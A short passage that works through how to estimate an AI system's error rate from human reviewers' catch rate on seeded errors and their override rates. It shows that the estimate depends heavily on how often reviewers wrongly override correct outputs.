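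Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of planted errors, wrongly override 0.5 percent of correct outputs, and override 1.69 percent of real files. The AI's error rate is then about 2 percent. This estimate is sensitive to the rate of wrong overrides. If reviewers wrongly overrode 1 percent of correct outputs, the same overall override rate would imply an AI error rate of only 1.2 percent. An agency would need well over 100 seeded files without errors to distinguish a wrong-override rate of 0.5 percent from one of 1 percent.
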